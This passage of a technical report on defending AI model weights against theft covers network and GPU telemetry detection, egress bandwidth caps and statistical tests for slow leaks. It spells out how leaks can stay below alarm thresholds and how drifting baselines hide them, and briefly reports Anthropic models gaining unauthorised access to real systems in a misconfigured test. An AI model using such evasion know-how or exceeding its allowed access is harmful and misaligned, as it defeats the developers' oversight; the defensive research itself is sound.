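The training runs adjusted two existing models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a small mixture-of-experts model. The inference runs generated text, images and short videos. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication because the servers work separately and only occasionally combine their results. In these runs they did so every 500 steps.

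| Activity | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB per second on average |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.2 GB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Loading a model before inference | A brief spike above 1 MB per second |

Ordinary training produced roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as text generation. A rough calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, gave a similar ratio. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert at 1 MB per second and another at 2 GB in an hour. DiLoCo cut a run's total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its traffic spikes still set off the alerts.

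The loading spike is the most relevant result for theft, because loading a model sends a full copy of the weights in one direction, just as a theft does. The spike broke the limit in an otherwise compliant run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, looking at totals over a longer period, or sending models through a trusted server that checks them first. Allowing bursts would be dangerous, because a stolen copy could be one of them. The trusted server is closer to the transfer ledger, which approves each load individually.

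Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the limits of their small test. Their models fit on one or two GPUs, whereas production systems spread a model over dozens and combine several kinds of parallelism. They did not test reinforcement learning, and they chose the thresholds mainly by looking at graphs. Their software ran on the servers it monitored, so whoever controlled a server could falsify its readings. The software also did not cover the management network. The 15-second samples could miss a short burst, which is why they found total bytes over an hour more reliable than momentary rates.

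The experiment classified workloads, and nobody copied weights out of the cluster, so it gives no detection rate for theft. The gap it measured wouldn't help detect theft during a training job, because heavy traffic is normal there. It could help on machines that only run evaluations or serve a model. At 10 KB per second, an hour of text generation produces 36 MB of traffic, and a 2 TB copy is about 55,000 times as large.

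### Classifying workloads from telemetry

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to tell training from other GPU workloads. They used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours.

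The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, but it wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the non-training samples as training. At 5.76 million tests a day, that rate would produce about 176,000 false alarms. Many would come from the same few workloads, so grouping them would help, but a classifier with this error rate would still be unusable as an alarm on its own.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on deliberately disguised workloads. It recognised every kind of disguise it had seen in training. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest kinds it had not seen, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. But it detected at least 99.6 percent of multi-GPU training, even when the method of disguise was new. All these results assume that nobody can falsify the readings.

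A classifier like this could provide another independent sign that an evaluation listed in the transfer ledger really ran. But it would probably miss a copy taken from a machine that was also doing its normal work, because sending data through a network card needs little of the GPU's computing power.

Measuring electrical current with a probe avoids falsified software readings, because an intruder who controls the server's software can't alter what the probe reports. The GPU's activity still affects the measurement, however. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 GPU to record 17 models in training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads.

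Most studies of this kind classify short recordings, so their results are little help in estimating how many false alarms a system that runs all day would raise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested detectors as continuous monitors on 62 longer runs, but those runs total only 23.4 hours. A test every five minutes would run only 281 times in that period, and a detector with no false alarms in those tests could still have a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, which would mean 57,600 false alarms a day in the cluster above.

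### Published tests of theft detection

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how well any method detects the theft of weights inside a training fabric. The evidence for the five tests comes from research on network faults and workload classification, and from the arithmetic of the job.

The closest work on weight theft concerns the answers a model sends to users, where a compromised server could encode pieces of the weights in its choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the answers match what the model should have produced, and it calculates limits on how much data could leave unnoticed. This resembles a residual test, but with predicted words instead of predicted bytes.

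*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested this kind of check on four models. Small rounding differences between machines change some words in a model's answers even when nobody is stealing anything. Used as an immediate alarm, the earlier paper's classification flagged every harmless series of 250 answers and none of the series from a simple attack. A method that added up evidence over time detected all the simple attacks, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on the harmless series. It missed several attacks by a better-informed thief.

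Those results matter for network monitoring because a test that seems reasonable for a single observation can fail completely when someone repeats it. The detection rates don't apply to a training fabric, because words in an answer and bytes in a fabric vary for different reasons. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) describes a classifier that separated theft from legitimate use of an anonymity network with 91 percent accuracy. That figure doesn't apply either, because a training fabric carries no anonymity-network traffic.

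### Fixed rules or learned detectors

The five tests are fixed rules that compare traffic with a table or a calculated limit. A learned detector uses past measurements to work out what normal traffic looks like, then flags anything unusual. It could catch a pattern that nobody thought to write a rule for, and it might narrow the wide limits that a defender has to allow for mixture-of-experts traffic.

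The main difficulty is that developers lack recordings of real thefts from training fabrics, so they can train the detector only on normal traffic or simulated thefts. Rahman and Tajdari's results show how far a detector's accuracy can fall on something new, and a real theft would probably be new to it.

Some published methods are also only modestly accurate. *eACGM* (2025) used a learned model to find faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into machine-learning systems. It was right about 65 percent of the time for hardware problems and 85 percent for communication problems, the best results among the seven methods it compared. Higher figures may also be unreliable. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) examined learned classifiers for encrypted traffic and found flaws in how researchers had prepared the data and trained the models.

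A learned baseline can also drift. Many detectors keep updating the baseline so that they don't raise an alarm after every legitimate change. Suppose a detector compares each port's traffic with its average over the previous day and allows a 5 percent increase. If traffic grew by 1 percent a day, the detector would never raise an alarm, yet after 30 days it would accept 35 percent more traffic than at the start. For a port in the reference job, that is an extra 6.5 GB per step.

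Liu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in network delays. Their short-term test compares recent measurements with one another and can come to treat a slow decline as normal, so they added a test that compares each half hour with a fixed earlier reference. FlowPulse, by Krebs and colleagues, replaces a learned baseline when a fault heals and traffic spreads more evenly over the links, which is safer than updating the baseline after every change.

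The expected-traffic table does not drift if it changes only when someone approves a new job configuration. But an outdated table produces alarms after every legitimate change, and tired operators may respond by loosening the limits. Each exception therefore needs a reason and an expiry date.

A learned detector is most useful after the fixed rules have run. It can rank the remaining residuals by how unusual they are, so that investigators look at the strangest first. An unusual score could also count as one of the two signs for an alert, if the other comes from a fixed rule and a different source of data.

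## Capping outbound bandwidth around the weights

Detection helps only if someone acts on the alert in time, and a fast connection can transfer 2 TB in under a minute. An egress cap, an enforced limit on how fast data can leave a network zone, slows a theft even if no one has noticed it.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping outbound bandwidth in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Model weights take up terabytes, while the answers, logs and test results that need to leave the same machines are mostly text. If the outbound connection is slow enough, even an intruder who controls every server behind it can't move the weights out within a useful time. The cap only limits the number of bytes, so it doesn't need to recognise weights or tell a thief from an employee. It wouldn't protect most secrets, because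 they are small. A password fits in one packet, and a limit tight enough to keep it in would stop all other traffic too.

Even with a cap, an intruder could run the model on the developer's own machines and send out only the answers. Redwood Research considers this a serious problem, but probably much less bad than losing the weights. The intruder could also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data center, though this would occupy many GPUs for a long time and be hard to hide. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building, but a cap that left thieves no easier option would be a big improvement.

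### Size divided by rate

The shortest possible time for a theft is

time = size ÷ rate.

File sizes are usually in bytes and network speeds in bits, so the reference job's 2 TB of weights count as 16 trillion bits.

| Outbound rate | Most data that can leave in a day | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 4,320 TB | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours |
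| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 TB | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 GB | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 185 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection continuously. Sharing it with legitimate traffic would slow the theft, but a smaller copy would speed it up. A version of the reference model converted for serving is 1 TB, which halves every time in the table, and compression could shrink it further. The defender should therefore calculate these times from the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

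Whether 18.5 days is long enough depends on how quickly the defender finds intruders and how long the model stays valuable. A team that usually finds an intruder within a week could accept 18.5 days, but that is too short for a team that takes months. The defender can also choose the time first and calculate the cap from it. Keeping a 1 TB copy from getting out within a year requires a cap of about 0.25 megabits per second.

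The bandwidth caps on separate exits add up. If ten sites hold the same model and each may send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and have the whole model in less than two days. The defender should set one total cap for the model and divide it among the sites.

### Why the cap belongs at the boundary

Inside the cluster, no bandwidth cap would both allow training and prevent theft. A port in the reference job sends about 18.7 GB per 20-second step, which would take more than four hours at 10 megabits per second. A cap at the port's normal average, about 7.5 gigabits per second, would allow training, but one port could then send a full copy of the weights in 36 minutes. If all 256 GPUs in a replica sent their own shares, sending the full copy would take about eight seconds.

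The storage network has the same problem. At 10 megabits per second, a single 14 TB checkpoint would take about 130 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed limiting traffic between servers to prevent training. A developer who wants to train has to keep the network between servers fast and instead cap the bandwidth leaving the full set of systems that training needs.

### Caps in force and caps proposed

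Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has capped the bandwidth leaving the environments that hold its model weights since May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), named for a tier in the company's own safety policy, describes these controls as "preliminary". Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls at the time and singled this one out as more unusual and experimental than the rest.

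Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that getting the weights out undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised many of the company's systems. The cap also helps with detection, because Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Setting up the controls forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which is useful even before the limits are tight.

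Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists egress controls first among ten notable measures, but says only that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Its April risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview uses the same words. Both documents say that Anthropic's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new attack methods. Neither gives a rate, so an outsider can't use the formula to work out how long a theft would take.

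Anthropic still listed egress limits among its ten controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the cap may have weaknesses that the public version omits.

At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, but not how much. If a thief took over an approved connection, a cap would still limit the amount of data they could send through it.

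The strictest proposal is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The "SL5" in its title stands for Security Level 5, the level on RAND's 2024 scale meant for attacks by the most capable states. The draft places its cap under SC-7(10), a control in the US government's security catalogue that requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and to test whether they can. The hardware limit on each weight enclave is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft leaves the rate open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers.

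| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls | In force since May 2025 |
| Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic from its clusters | In force by August 2026 |
| Isolated environments for Anthropic's inference systems | Planned |
| Hardware cap around weight enclaves, by Thiergart and colleagues | Draft, with no rate set |
| Upload limit combined with compressed answers, by Redwood Research | Proposal |

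In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a small prototype and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the prototype as isolated networks with "green lines", meaning limited remote connections, built to test how much they would slow people's work. Most of the effort had gone into measuring this slowdown, and the company had not concentrated on the physical security that would go with such a network.

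### Drawing the boundary

The boundary has to enclose every machine that can read the weights. In the reference job, these are the GPUs, the checkpoint storage, the backup system, and the machines that evaluate or convert the model. If the job used reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers would also belong inside. The defender then has to run every cable leaving this group through one exit.

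Thiergart and colleagues also put researchers' work on the model's internals inside the enclave, since it needs direct access to the weights. Experiments by AI models run outside the enclave, in a wider network with no connection to the outside world. A thief would therefore have to get a copy of the weights past the cap and then out of the wider network.

Redwood Research proposes a similar arrangement of nested data centers. The inner one holds the weights, the intermediate one is for approved researchers who use the model heavily, and the outer one serves the public. The researchers can have a faster connection to the model than anyone outside because much of their data doesn't need to leave the building. If the inner connection ran at 1 gigabit per second, a thief could move the weights to the researchers' zone in 4.4 hours, but sending the copy outside would still be subject to the slower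 outer cap.

### Deciding what may leave

Some ordinary data is larger than it looks. Suppose each of the reference job's 16,384 GPUs reported 20 readings per step, at 8 bytes each:

- 16,384 × 20 × 8 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB per step;
- 2.6 MB ÷ 20 seconds ≈ 131 KB per second, or about 1 megabit per second.

These readings alone would use up a cap of 1 megabit per second. If a program inside the boundary calculated the average, lowest and highest value of each reading, only 480 bytes per step would have to leave, or about 2 MB a day.

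Monitoring data is an even bigger problem. The sampled packet headers from the fabric alone come to 384 megabits per second, and an outbound link fast enough to carry them would also make it easy to steal the weights. The collector therefore has to be inside the boundary and should send out only alerts and summaries.

Other outputs can shrink in the same way. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing these steps before the answer leaves the enclave. They also suggest sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside can carry out. Redwood Research gives the example of a system that writes several answers and picks the best. If it writes 16, the other 15 can stay inside, where another AI can check them and investigators can review them later.

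This kind of trimming is already common for other reasons. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shows users a summary of its newer models' reasoning by default, to make it harder for competitors to train on the full reasoning. A summary also uses less outbound bandwidth, as long as the program that writes it runs inside the boundary.

After trimming, an invented daily budget for the reference job might be:

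| What leaves | Per day |
|---|---|
| Summaries of GPU readings | 2 MB |
| Filtered logs and error reports | 2 GB |
| Evaluation results | 1 GB |
| Security alerts and traffic summaries | 1 GB |
| Staff logins | 1 GB |
| **Total** | **About 5 GB** |

The legitimate traffic averages about 0.46 megabits per second, so a cap of 1 megabit per second would leave room for busy days. A thief limited to the unused 5.8 GB a day would need about 345 days to take 2 TB. A thief who could also stop the legitimate traffic would need 185 days, but someone should notice the missing logs long before then.

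Incoming data needs its own path because a cap on outbound traffic also slows downloads. An ordinary internet transfer sends back confirmations that add up to roughly 2 percent of the data received. With an outbound cap of 1 megabit per second, incoming data could arrive at only about 50 megabits per second, even if the confirmations used the whole allowance. Redwood Research suggests cables that physically carry data in only one direction. A one-way cable into the enclave could bring in training data at full speed without giving a thief a way to send the weights out, but it would need software that works without confirmations.

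### Enforcing the limit

The protected machines must not be able to change the cap, because it should still hold after an intruder has taken them over. A defender could enforce the cap with a slow link, a switch or a DPU.

A remote intruder can't raise the speed limit of a physically slow link, because that requires replacing equipment in the data center. A gigabit port set to 10 megabits per second doesn't offer the same protection, because a command can set it back. The slowest common Ethernet speed is 10 megabits per second, so a lower cap needs another kind of link, such as a serial cable. A slow link also treats all data alike, so a flood of routine logs could delay an urgent security alert.

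A switch can limit traffic by dropping or delaying packets above a set rate. Many switches already have this feature, and it allows separate limits for logs, logins and alerts. But the limit is a setting, so anyone with the right administrator account can raise it in seconds. The defender also has to check how large a burst the switch allows, because the most that can leave is

burst allowance + rate × time.

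If the weights take up 2 TB, a 1 GB burst allowance hardly matters, but a 1 TB allowance would let half of them out at full speed.

A DPU (data-processing unit), the kind of network card that Chen and colleagues used to check RDMA traffic, can apply a separate limit to each server or job and record which server the data came from. But it runs much more software than a simple link does, and it sits inside the server it is supposed to restrict. Small limits on many servers also add up. If each of the reference job's 2,048 servers could send 1 megabit per second, together they could send 2 TB in a little over two hours.

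| | Slow link | Switch | DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the limit | Top speed of the hardware | A setting | Software on the card |
| How an intruder could raise it | Only by replacing equipment on site | With an administrator account or a flaw in the switch | With an administrator account or a flaw in the card |
| Separate limits for different traffic | No | Yes | Yes, for each server or job |
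| Best place | The single exit | Just inside the exit | On each server |

Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical, hardware-enforced limit but don't choose a device. The slow link comes closest to what they describe. The switch and the DPUs work well behind it, where they can keep normal traffic below the hard limit and show which server is using the most bandwidth.

Recent experience also favours enforcing the cap in hardware rather than through settings. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the testing environment, which belonged to an outside company. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. The models did not steal any weights, but a similar mistake could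 remove a cap that exists only as a setting.

Settings are easier to trust if software checks them regularly. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code to check that machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. A developer could add a test that tries to send harmless data faster than the cap allows.

Redwood Research would also measure outbound data in several independent ways. Passive taps can feed several monitors, ideally made by different manufacturing processes so that they don't share a hidden flaw. Each monitor can be very simple, with no internet connection and only a display that staff read in person. If the cap failed, the monitors would show more data leaving than the cap allows. A thief could also hide a little information in the timing of messages, which a byte count would miss, but Redwood Research expects this to be negligible if the equipment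 running the cable is secure.

### Transfers too large for the cap

A cap this tight also blocks some legitimate transfers, especially in training across several sites. If half the reference job's replicas were in another building, each building could first add up its own gradients, but it would still have to send 2 TB to the other at every step. At 10 megabits per second, a step that normally takes 20 seconds would take more than 18 days.

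Communicating less often doesn't solve this. With DiLoCo, the method Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, the two halves might combine their results only every 500 steps, or about every 2.8 hours. Each building would still need to send an average of 1.6 gigabits per second, 160 times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a reinforcement-learning job could instead exchange gradients once a day on physical disks. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against states. If so, the rule against connecting enclaves might loosen, but any connection fast enough to carry gradients would also let a thief copy the weights out quickly.

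Delivering a finished model is easier because it happens less often. Sending the 1 TB serving version of the reference model to an inference site would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A courier could deliver it on an encrypted disk in six hours, an effective rate of about 370 megabits per second. Using a courier works for a new model every few weeks, but not for reinforcement learning with answer-writing machines at another site, because those machines need new weights far too often. Even an update reduced to 20 GB would take 4.4 hours to send at the capped rate, so these machines have to be in the same enclave as the training job.

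Physical disks bring back a risk that the building's security is meant to remove. Redwood Research describes a data center with a single entrance, where only staff can leave, and only after a thorough search. Regular courier shipments are an exception to that rule. Each disk should have an entry in the transfer ledger, with its destination and the two people who approved it, and its decryption key should travel separately. The enclave also needs a record of the data written to each disk, since a disk approved for a 1 TB model may have room for much more.

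The most dangerous exceptions are temporary increases in the cap itself. Raising the limit from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second for 4.4 hours lets out as much data as 18.5 days at the normal rate. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the next steps for its security controls in general, which suggests that these are a problem in practice. A slow link helps because nobody can raise its speed for convenience. If a developer does allow exceptions, each should cover a fixed number of bytes to one destination, because a time limit alone doesn't cap the volume.

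### When the outputs are larger than the weights

The main objection to a cap is that a busy inference site may send out as many bytes of text in a day as there are in the model's weights. A limit high enough to serve customers would then also allow a thief to send out the weights.

Redwood Research cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At roughly 6 bytes per word, that is 600 GB a day, so OpenAI sent its customers as much data as the reference model's weights contain about every three days. The figure dates from the time of GPT-4 and covers all of the company's models. Usage has grown a great deal since, and at ten times the volume, the outputs would match the size of the weights every eight hours. Images and video increase the volume further, since a 1 MB image takes up as much space as about 170,000 words.

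Greenblatt's first reply is to compress the answers, using a weaker model that the developer could afford to lose. The strong model runs in the inner data center, and copies of the weak model run in both the inner and the outer one. It works as follows:

1. The outer data center receives a question and passes it inside with an identifying number.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The weak model in the inner data center predicts each next token of that answer. A method called arithmetic coding stores tokens that it predicted well in very few bits and surprising ones in more.
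4. The compressed answer crosses the boundary with its number.
5. The weak model in the outer data center makes the same predictions, which allows the software there to reconstruct the exact answer and send it to the user.

The question never has to be sent back out, which saves a lot of bandwidth because models usually read more text than they write. Greenblatt hoped that compression could reach 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment, Fabien Roger fine-tuned a larger model from the Pythia family on question-and-answer examples, trained a smaller one to imitate its answers, and measured how well the smaller model predicted those answers. The result was below 1 bit per token. Compression improved as the models grew, but Redwood Research thought 0.1 bits unlikely unless developers also trained the strong model to be more predictable. The larger model in the experiment always chose its most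 likely next token, but real services often pick tokens with some randomness, which would probably make the answers harder to compress.

The table shows the daily output at two volumes and how long each would take to add up to 2 TB, assuming ten tokens for every seven words.

| Form of the answers | 100 billion words a day | 1 trillion words a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 600 GB; 3.3 days | 6 TB; 8 hours |
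| 1 bit per token | 18 GB; 112 days | 180 GB; 11 days |
| 0.1 bits per token | 1.8 GB; about 3 years | 18 GB; 112 days |

The level of compression achieved in the experiment would therefore make an otherwise impossible cap plausible at the lower volume, but not clearly at the higher one. The developer would also have to lower the cap to match, because compression alone leaves more unused bandwidth for a thief.

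His second reply is economic. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for training efficiently, a developer uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Redwood Research argues that a developer's best model probably won't generate more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it saw in training, because with that much use it would have been worth paying for a better model. For the reference model, the upper end is 2,000 trillion tokens, which at 1 bit each would take up 250 TB, or 125 times the size of the weights. If the model generated only as many tokens as it saw in training, they would take up 2.5 TB, about the same as the weights. The argument leaves a wide range, and Redwood Research acknowledges that it doesn't apply to cheaper models, which developers deliberately keep small so that they can serve huge numbers of users.

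Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, then a distant prospect. He assumed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that it would write a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights. This favourable result depends on the model being so large. For the 2 TB reference model, the same books would take up five times as much space as the weights.

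Outbound traffic may add up to the size of the weights within a given period, but a thief couldn't necessarily take the weights in that time, because most of the traffic is real answers to real users. The thief would have to make up many false requests or hide pieces of the weights in real answers, and users or automatic checks might notice either. Redwood Research also suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, for example by shuffling the order of its neurons. Pieces stolen on different days would then not fit together unless the thief worked out how to undo the rearrangement.

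Thiergart and colleagues avoid the objection by limiting their network to training and internal use. It has no outside connection, so it couldn't serve the public. They argue that the value of the most capable models will increasingly come from the research they do inside the company. Where the outputs are not much smaller than the weights, their draft requires other controls instead. A developer that depends on paying customers may find such a network hard to accept for its main product, but could still use one for models it has not yet released.

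A Redwood Research post by Greenblatt gives upload limits about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ruling out everything short of physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Greenblatt is not a security expert and had not asked one to review the post. The estimates are for a site that serves a model to users, where the main uncertainty is the volume of outputs. A training cluster like the reference job's sends out about 5 GB a day, so the case for capping its uploads is considerably stronger, until the finished model moves to a site with customers.

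## Detecting slow transfers below the cap

An egress cap limits how fast weights can be stolen, but a patient thief can stay below both the cap and the threshold of any alarm that measures each hour's traffic separately. The defender therefore has to work out how much data could leave at a rate too low to trigger an hourly alarm, and how long that would take.

Suppose the residual at a boundary varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10 GB. If the variation follows a bell curve, an hourly alarm set at five standard deviations, or 50 GB, would go off by mistake about once in 400 years. But if an extra 10 GB left every hour, 2 TB would be gone in just over eight days, and the alarm would have less than a 1 percent chance of going off in that time. A test that adds up the hourly residuals would detect the transfer after about one day.

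### The slow-transfer bound

Let σ be the standard deviation of the residual in one interval, and let r be a steady leak in bytes per interval. If the noise in each interval is independent of the others, then after n intervals:

- the leak adds up to n × r;
- the noise adds up to only about σ√n, because high and low intervals partly cancel out;
- a cumulative test set at z standard deviations fires when n × r = zσ√n, which is after n = (zσ/r)² intervals.

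Moving S bytes takes S/r intervals. To finish before the test fires, the thief needs S/r to be no more than (zσ/r)², so the leak can be at most z²σ²/S per interval. At that rate the transfer takes

S/r = S²/(z²σ²) intervals.

For S = 2 TB, z = 5 and hourly intervals, this gives:

- with σ = 10 GB, (2,000 ÷ 50)² = 1,600 hours, or about 67 days;
- with σ = 1 GB, (2,000 ÷ 5)² = 160,000 hours, or about 18 years.

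A slower leak is harder to notice, so more data is gone by the time the test fires. With σ at 10 GB:

| Leak per hour | Time to move 2 TB | Time until the test fires | Data gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 8 days | 25 hours | 250 GB |
| 5 GB | 17 days | 4 days | 500 GB |
| 2.5 GB | 33 days | 17 days | 1 TB |
| 1.25 GB | 67 days | 67 days | 2 TB |

A transfer spread over 67 days only just reaches the threshold, so the test has a roughly even chance of catching it. The test would catch a transfer completed in 34 days about 98 percent of the time.

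The defender can lengthen these times by lowering z. Five standard deviations makes sense for a test that runs millions of times a day, but a monthly total for a single boundary is tested far less often. At three standard deviations, a monthly test would raise a false alarm about once in 60 years, and the 67 days would become 185.

### Why a quiet boundary helps so much

Reducing the noise, σ, tenfold makes the transfer take a hundred times as long, because σ is squared in the formula. Much of the work in designing the boundary also lowers σ. Trimming logs and sending them on a fixed schedule makes the traffic smaller and more regular. Recording each approved transfer in the ledger means the test has to allow only for traffic that nobody predicted.

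An hourly σ of 10 GB would suit a busy boundary with a cap of perhaps 100 megabits per second. The reference job sends out only about 5 GB a day under a cap of 1 megabit per second, so its σ might be 0.1 GB per hour. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need 345 days to take 2 TB, but a cumulative test would detect the theft within about five hours, after roughly 1 GB had left. The formula implies that a transfer slow enough to escape the test would take more than 1,800 years, but that figure is unreliable because the formula's assumptions would fail long before then.

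The formula is closely related to a result in the theory of hidden communication. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes a square-root law, under which the amount of data a sender can pass unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number of times they use the channel. A transfer that runs four times as long can therefore carry only twice as much data unnoticed. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that the law doesn't hold for every channel, and that some let a sender pass data undetected at a steady rate.

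The formula also squares S, the size of the copy. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of quality, so the defender should set S to the size of the smallest copy worth stealing instead of the nominal 2 TB. At 125 GB, all the times the formula gives fall by a factor of 256, so the 67 days become about six hours and the 18 years become 26 days. At the reference job's quieter boundary, 125 GB would still take about seven years.

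### Correlated noise and learned baselines

The formula assumes that traffic in each hour is independent of traffic in the hour before. In practice, a large set of evaluations might produce extra results all afternoon, which makes the noise average out more slowly. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ again for each additional hour between them, the variance of the total over many hours grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). That factor is 3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 19 for a correlation of 0.9, and the minimum transfer time shrinks by about the same factor.

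The formula also assumes that the defender knows the true average. Suppose the defender instead estimates it from one clean month, or 720 hours, of normal traffic. With σ at 10 GB, the estimate will typically be wrong by σ/√720, or about 0.37 GB per hour. Random noise cancels out over time, but this error is the same every hour, so it adds up like a leak.

A baseline that the system keeps relearning is even worse, because the leak becomes part of it. If the baseline is always the average of the latest 30 days, the accumulated residual stops growing after 30 days, at half of what leaked in that time. A leak too small to set off the test by then can continue undetected indefinitely.

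| Conditions | Minimum time for 2 TB, σ = 10 GB | Minimum time for 2 TB, σ = 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, average known exactly | 67 days | 18 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring hours | 22 days | 6 years |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours | 4 days | 1 year |
| Average measured once, over a clean month | 32 days | 14 months |
| Average relearned from the latest 30 days | 27 days | 9 months |

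With a learned baseline, a tenfold drop in noise makes the transfer only about 10 to 14 times longer, instead of 100. To benefit fully from a quiet boundary, the defender therefore needs an equally good prediction of normal traffic. Calculating that prediction from the job's configuration avoids the errors of a learned baseline, but the defender still has to measure the correlation instead of assuming it is zero.

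### Cumulative-sum tests

A simple running total has two faults. It needs a starting date, and if the theft begins years later, the noise accumulated in between can hide it. It will also eventually raise a false alarm if someone checks it every hour, because a random total sooner or later strays beyond any fixed number of standard deviations.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids the first fault by keeping a running total that never falls below zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives the standard version, in which each measurement raises the total if it looks more like a change than like normal behaviour, and lowers it otherwise.

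For a leak of 10 GB per hour with σ at 10 GB, the defender would subtract an allowance of 5 GB, half the leak, from each hour's residual. Residuals of 12, −3 and 9 GB would then give:

- 0 + 12 − 5 = 7 GB;
- 7 − 3 − 5 = −1 GB, which the test resets to zero;
- 0 + 9 − 5 = 4 GB.

With an alarm threshold of about 107 GB, false alarms would occur at most about once every ten years. A leak of 10 GB per hour would raise the total by 5 GB per hour on average, so the total would cross the threshold in about 21 hours.

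CUSUM is close to the fastest test possible. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies it to errors in a model's answers, explains why there is a limit. Each measurement supplies a certain average amount of evidence, and rarer false alarms require more evidence before the alarm. If γ is the average number of intervals between false alarms, the shortest possible delay for bell-curve noise is roughly

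2 × ln γ × (σ/r)² intervals.

This has the same form as the earlier result, with 2 ln γ in place of z². For one false alarm in ten years of hourly checks, 2 ln γ is about 23, close to the 25 that z = 5 gives. The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so going from one false alarm a year to one in ten years lengthens it by only a quarter.

This no longer works for very faint leaks. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows how often the defender tolerates false alarms and keeps the change correspondingly small. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, so the test is hardly better than chance. With σ at 10 GB and one false alarm in ten years, their formulas imply that this happens at a leak rate of around 50 MB per hour. Moving 2 TB at that rate would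 take nearly five years.

The allowance also has to suit the leak's rate. A test with a 5 GB allowance would barely respond to a leak of 1 GB per hour, because the total would usually fall. The defender can run several tests in parallel, such as for leaks of 10, 1 and 0.1 GB per hour. Each test adds false alarms, so each needs a slightly higher threshold.

### Long-term byte budgets

A byte budget is simpler than a statistical test. It limits how much data may go to one destination over a long period. If the total exceeds the limit, someone has to investigate, even if no single day looked unusual.

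In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (2013), Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues tested this idea on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Most networks have to allow these lookups, and an intruder can misuse them to send data out. The researchers calculated the most information each computer's lookups could be carrying to each internet domain, and flagged any total above 4 kB a day. They didn't try to recognise suspicious lookups, because they found that harmless ones could look just as strange.

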